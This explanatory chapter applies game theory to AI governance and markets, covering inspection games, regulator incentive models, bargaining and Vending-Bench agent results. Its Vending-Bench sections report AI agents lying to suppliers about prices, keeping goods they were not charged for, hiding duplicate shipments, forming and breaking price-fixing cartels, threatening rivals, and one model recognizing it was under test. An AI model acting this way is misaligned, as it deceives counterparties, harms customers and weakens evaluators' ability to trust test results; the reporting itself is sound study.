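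The American side was divided too. Kessler had pressed his own staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. National security experts had already objected when the administration resumed sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would receive the chips, criticized the H200 decision in January 2026.

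The case doesn't rule out every two-player model. An analyst could give China a payoff that rises with computing power but falls when imports hurt Chinese chipmakers. Such a government, acting as a single player, might well buy a few chips. But this model fits partly because the analyst can choose the payoffs after seeing the result, which is also true of an explanation with five parties. The outcome also supports one argument for using two players, since the governments could limit a trade that the seller and the buyers wanted.

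An American official who treats China as one player could still misjudge its progress. The official might take the small purchases as a sign that Chinese developers already had enough chips, when the bottleneck described by Feng's analysts suggests they had too few.

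## Regulators and suppliers with aims of their own

In the dispute over chip exports, Nvidia wanted to sell to Chinese developers while governments on both sides limited the trade. A single-adversary model built for one of those developers, like the one Khan and Ghose built for a telecom provider, would treat Nvidia and the governments as a single hostile player. But suppliers' desire to sell and regulators' need to protect their budgets affect how they act.

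### When a regulator decides whether to inspect

An inspection game models a regulator that can't watch everything. Suppose an AI company gains 2 by cutting corners on safety and loses 10 if it is caught. The regulator loses 1 by inspecting, but an inspection prevents harm worth 4 if the company is cutting corners. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The table shows the company's payoff first and the regulator's second.

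| | Regulator inspects | Regulator stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Company cuts corners | −8, −1 | 2, −4 |

If the regulator always inspected, the company would comply and the inspections would be a waste of money. If the regulator never inspected, the company would cut corners. So both sides have to randomize. When the regulator inspects with probability q, cutting corners earns the company 2 − 10q on average, which is zero when q is 0.2. When the company cuts corners with probability p, an inspection prevents 4p of harm on average, which equals its cost when p is 0.25. In equilibrium, the regulator inspects 20% of the time and the company cuts corners 25% of the time.

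A purely hostile regulator would ignore the cost of inspections and always inspect, because an inspection never helps the company and hurts it badly if it is cutting corners. The company would then always comply. The hostile model gets the company's expected payoff right, since it is 0 in both models. But it predicts constant inspection and perfect compliance, while in equilibrium the company gets away with cutting corners 20% of the time and causes an average harm of 0.8.

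The two models also differ on the effect of a larger fine. If the fine doubles to 20, the regulator needs to inspect only 10% of the time to keep the company indifferent. The company still cuts corners 25% of the time, because that figure depends only on the regulator's costs and benefits. With fewer inspections, the average harm rises slightly, to 0.9. Making inspections cheaper works better. If they cost 0.5, the company cuts corners only 12.5% of the time. In the hostile model, neither reform would change anything.

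The regulator can do better still by announcing its odds in advance. If it commits to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time, the company's best choice is to comply, and the regulator's average loss from inspections and harm is little more than 0.2, compared with 1 in the equilibrium without commitment. As in matching pennies, the company can know the odds as long as it doesn't learn the outcome of the draw before choosing. Making the commitment credible is hard, because a regulator facing a company that always complies could save money by not inspecting.

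### Regulators who copy whatever pays

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds users to this contest and drops the assumption that anyone calculates an equilibrium. As in the evolutionary model of the two-company race, people tend to copy others in the same role who are doing better. In each encounter, a user decides whether to adopt an AI system, its creator decides whether to follow safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to enforce them.

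In the main examples, a creator earns 4 if the user adopts the system, and following the rules costs it 0.5. An unsafe creator loses 1.5 if it sells to a user and the regulator enforces the rules. The regulator receives 4 in funding whenever a user adopts AI. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5 in the cheap case, plus 0.5 if it has to punish someone. A safe system is worth 4 to the user. An unsafe one is worth less and may harm the user.

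In the basic version, regulators receive the same funding whether or not they enforce anything. Enforcement only costs them money, so they learn not to do it. Creators then have no reason to pay for safety, however severe the official punishment is. Users adopt unsafe AI if it is still better than nothing and avoid AI if it isn't.

One remedy is for the government to reward regulators that catch unsafe creators. In one set of simulations, the reward is 1.5 more than the cost of punishing a creator. If all users adopt AI, regulators do better by enforcing the rules whenever more than a third of creators are unsafe, and creators do better by being safe whenever more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. This can produce a cycle. When many creators are unsafe, more regulators enforce the rules, which leads more creators to be safe. But once most creators are safe, regulators have little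 left to catch and stop enforcing, so unsafe creators return. Alalawi and colleagues found such cycles in some simulations, while in others users never came to trust AI and regulation never took hold.

The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a reputation for enforcing the rules. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses its funding, so it has a reason to continue even when every creator is already safe. In that case, enforcement costs 0.5 and brings in 4 from each user who trusts on this condition, so the regulator gains from enforcing as long as more than one user in eight does so. In simulated populations of 100 users, 100 creators and 100 regulators, this conditional trust was enough for enforcement, safe development and trust to spread together, even when unsafe AI was harmful to users.

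It fails when enforcement costs more than the funding covers, for example 5 against funding of 4. In that case, if unsafe AI is harmful, neither trust nor safe development spreads. If unsafe AI is still useful, conditional trust reduces adoption, because users turn down systems they would otherwise have accepted. Safe development therefore spreads when creators expect to lose more from being caught than safety costs them, and when regulators still gain from enforcing the rules after creators have started to comply.

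A model with a hostile regulator can't represent this outcome, because the creator benefits from being regulated. Enforcement persuades users to buy, and a safe creator then earns 3.5. A creator that planned for the worst would assume that nobody will buy. It would then get −0.5 for following the rules and 0 for ignoring them, so its minimax choice is to ignore them. In the inspection game, the minimax choice was to comply. The choice differs here because the worst case is having no customers, which means the creator can't recover the money it spends on safety.

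The figures are assumptions rather than measurements, and the result depends on users being able to tell which regulators do their job. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that governments publish information about how well regulators do their job and help pay for testing, which is expensive for large AI systems. They acknowledge that their model doesn't fully capture the race between AI companies, which could make cutting corners more tempting.

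### Paying private inspectors

Governments could also pay private regulators to check AI companies. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2023) compares two ways of doing this. A bounty pays the regulator only when it catches unsafe behavior. A "vigilant" incentive pays it unless it fails to detect unsafe behavior. Bova and colleagues find that vigilant incentives can deter companies from neglecting safety, while bounties destabilize the market.

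A simplified example suggests why. Suppose thorough testing costs a regulator 1 and always finds unsafe behavior, while a regulator that skips the tests finds nothing. The payment under either scheme is 4.

| Payment scheme and regulator | Company is safe | Company is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty, thorough | −1 | 3 |
| Bounty, careless | 0 | 0 |
| Vigilant, thorough | 3 | 3 |
| Vigilant, careless | 4 | 0 |

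Under a bounty, a thorough regulator loses money once companies behave well, so its own success may put it out of business. The vigilant payment keeps it solvent but doesn't remove the temptation to be careless. Under both schemes, thoroughness pays only if more than a quarter of companies are unsafe, the same threshold as in the inspection game. This fits Bova and colleagues' view that a market of private regulators still needs a watchful government regulator above it. Because overly generous payments can lead to overregulation, they also warn against them except where unsafe AI could do great harm to people outside the market.

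Users can do some of the inspecting themselves. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as checking a partner's actions less often, and models repeated dealings between users and AI creators in which both sides adapt. If users trust completely, creators come under pressure to shift more and more risk onto them. Creators therefore keep some of the risk only if users keep checking, which users can do more easily when checks take little effort.

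### Bargaining with a supplier

Dealing with a supplier differs from dealing with a regulator because both sides can gain. Suppose a computing cluster is worth 10 to a developer and costs a supplier 4 to provide. If they don't agree on a price, the developer can make other arrangements worth 2, and the supplier can rent the cluster to someone else at a profit of 1. A deal creates 6 in total, which is 3 more than the two would get without it. Any price between 5 and 8 leaves both better off.

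The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should settle where the product of their gains is largest. At price p, the developer gains 8 − p compared with no deal, and the supplier gains p − 5. The product is largest at a price of 6.5, which splits the extra 3 evenly and leaves the developer with 3.5 and the supplier with 2.5.

A hostile supplier would refuse to sell at any acceptable price, and the developer can't force a sale, so the developer's guaranteed value is 2. But a developer who expected a refusal and didn't ask would give up 1.5.

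The guaranteed value still matters in the negotiation because the developer falls back on it if the talks fail. If the developer found another arrangement worth 4, the price would drop to 5.5 and the developer's payoff would rise to 4.5, even if it never used that arrangement. A buyer may therefore be tempted to exaggerate its fallback when the supplier can't see it.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) applies bargaining to the supply of AI models. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it to a particular field, such as medicine or law. Improving the product costs both of them money, and they must agree on how to share the revenue before the product can reach the market. Depending on costs and its share of the revenue, the specialist may improve the model, profit from the generalist's work by selling the model unchanged, or decline to take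 part.

An example with invented numbers shows why the split matters. Suppose each point of quality brings in 10 in revenue, and either firm can add x points at a cost of x²/2. Each firm keeps improving the model until another point would cost it more than its share of the revenue from that point.

| Generalist's share | Points it adds | Points the specialist adds | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
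|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 48 | 18 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Revenue is 100 in every row, but the two firms earn a combined profit of 75 if they split the work evenly and 50 if the generalist does all the work. Costs rise faster than quality, so it is cheaper for both to do some of the work. The generalist would still like a larger share, so the firms have something to negotiate. A single-adversary model would give each firm a guaranteed value of 0, because a hostile partner could refuse to sign.

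### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated business in which agents have to deal with both honest and dishonest suppliers. A language model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and tries to have as much money in the bank as possible after one simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and a model that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

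Some suppliers quote absurd prices or offer one deal and try to deliver another. Honest suppliers also bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can ask for refunds at any time. Some of these problems come from outsiders with their own aims, while others are closer to bad luck. Khan and Ghose's worst-case calculation removes this distinction.

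By late September 2026, the leading models had reached these average balances, according to the project's leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
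| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Each average comes from only five or six runs, so small differences mean little. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best score in the table. Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools steadily throughout the year and find good prices by negotiating persistently or switching suppliers.

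The models weren't always honest either. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. Opus had exaggerated its fallback, as in the bargaining example, and this worked because the supplier had no way to check. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, which Andon Labs had not seen a GPT model do before, and it kept goods it was never charged for. Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A supplier would have turned away profitable customers if it had modeled these buyers as simply hostile, and would have sold too cheaply if it had believed everything they wrote.

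### Too much trust and too little

In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 lost money by trusting suppliers. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership", nearly as much as Opus 4.7 earned in an average year. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Trust doesn't explain all of its poor results, because it also often left its vending machine mostly empty.

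Claude Fable 5.2 had the opposite problem in November 2026. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, the model recognized the test and remembered the paper describing it. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business and took customer complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it never qualified for wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth. Some of its suspicions were justified, because the designers had included suppliers that cheat.

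Suspicion may not be the main reason for that result, since Fable 5.2 also bargained weakly and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had averaged only $5,422. Still, a worst-case planner would willingly accept the possible cost of small orders, which is easy to calculate.

Suppose an agent sells 100 bottles a week at $2.15. A reliable shop supplies them at $1.50, while an unknown wholesaler asks $1.00, paid in advance, and may never deliver. Over ten weeks, three plans give these profits:

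| Plan | Wholesaler is honest | Wholesaler never delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Buy only from the shop | $650 | $650 |
| Keep paying the wholesaler | $1,150 | −$1,000 |
| Order 10 bottles as a trial, then decide | $1,105 | $633.50 |

An agent that treats every supplier as hostile gives up $500 when the wholesaler is honest. An agent that trusts every supplier and accepts each new excuse loses $1,000 when the wholesaler is dishonest, which leaves it $1,650 worse off than if it had stayed with the shop. The trial order captures most of the gain at little risk, and it beats buying only from the shop if the wholesaler has at least a 4% chance of being honest.

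A clever cheat would deliver the trial order and then keep the first full payment. The agent would then make $490 before returning to the shop for good, and a trial would be worthwhile only if the chance that the supplier is honest is above 26%. A minimax planner would still refuse the trial, because $490 is less than $650. Savage made the same complaint with his example of the ladder.

### Rivals who agree on a price

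Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own machine. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored only on its own balance. In September 2026, Andon Labs ran four games between three models that had also run the business alone:

| Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

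Competition reduced the models' balances by 12% to 27%. A rival whose only aim was to ruin them could have sold at a loss all year and taken nearly every customer. These rivals also aimed to make money, which limited the damage they did.

The goal of making money also gave the agents a reason to collude. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose price-fixing in five Arena games. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were also run in 12 further business simulations each, and Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of them and Opus 4.8 in four. Later, Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5, the next version, considered and rejected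 collusion about thirty times and never took part.

AI agents have coordinated prices in other simulations too. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes sellers that could exchange messages during auctions. One seller, run by DeepSeek R1, had a cost of 65 and urged the others not to ask for less than 66.

Agreements between self-interested rivals don't always last. Reece (2026), summarizing a TechCrunch report, describes an Arena game in which all the models bought drinks for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 also broke agreements with rival agents, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

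Suppose three machines share 300 customers a week, who always buy the cheapest drink, and the agents running them have agreed to charge $2.15. Each machine sells 100 drinks and makes $65. An agent that charges $2.14 instead sells all 300 and makes $192, while the other two make nothing. If they retaliate with a price war that brings everyone down to $1.51, each makes $1 a week. The agent that broke the agreement gained $127 in one week but now makes $64 a week less than it would have by keeping it, so two weeks of price war cancel the gain. Opus 4.8 made this kind of threat when it warned a competitor that the competitor would be the first to go broke in a price war.

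The threat of punishment works only if there is time left to carry it out. Arena games end after a year, so cheating in the last week goes unpunished. By backward induction, agents then have no reason to cooperate in the week before, or in any earlier week. Agents that form cartels anyway depart from the minimax prediction, as do players in the centipede game who don't stop at once.

In this example, an agent that trusts its rivals' promises makes nothing in the week when one of them cheats. An agent that assumes they will always cheat sells at $1.51 from the beginning, and gives up $64 a week if the others would have kept their word. That $64 would come from customers, who would pay 64 cents more for each drink under the agreement. Such an agreement between real companies would be illegal in many countries. A merged environment player leaves out the conflict between rivals and customers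 because it puts them on the same side.

Models could also do well without colluding. GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation in its games against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and finished ahead of Fable 5, which proposed all the cartels and came last. Five games are too few to show that collusion caused this ranking. The agents may also behave differently in a real business. Fable 5 often justified its conduct by noting that the customers were simulated, and Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to fix prices because the simulation might punish it.

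Suspicion of rivals costs agents more when they have something legitimate to trade. Suppose one agent has 50 spare bottles that it expects to throw away, and another has run out and can sell them for $2.15 each. At $1.00 per bottle, the first agent gains $50 and the second gains $57.50. An agent that treats every offer from a rival as a trick gives up its gain, even though it could inspect the bottles before paying.
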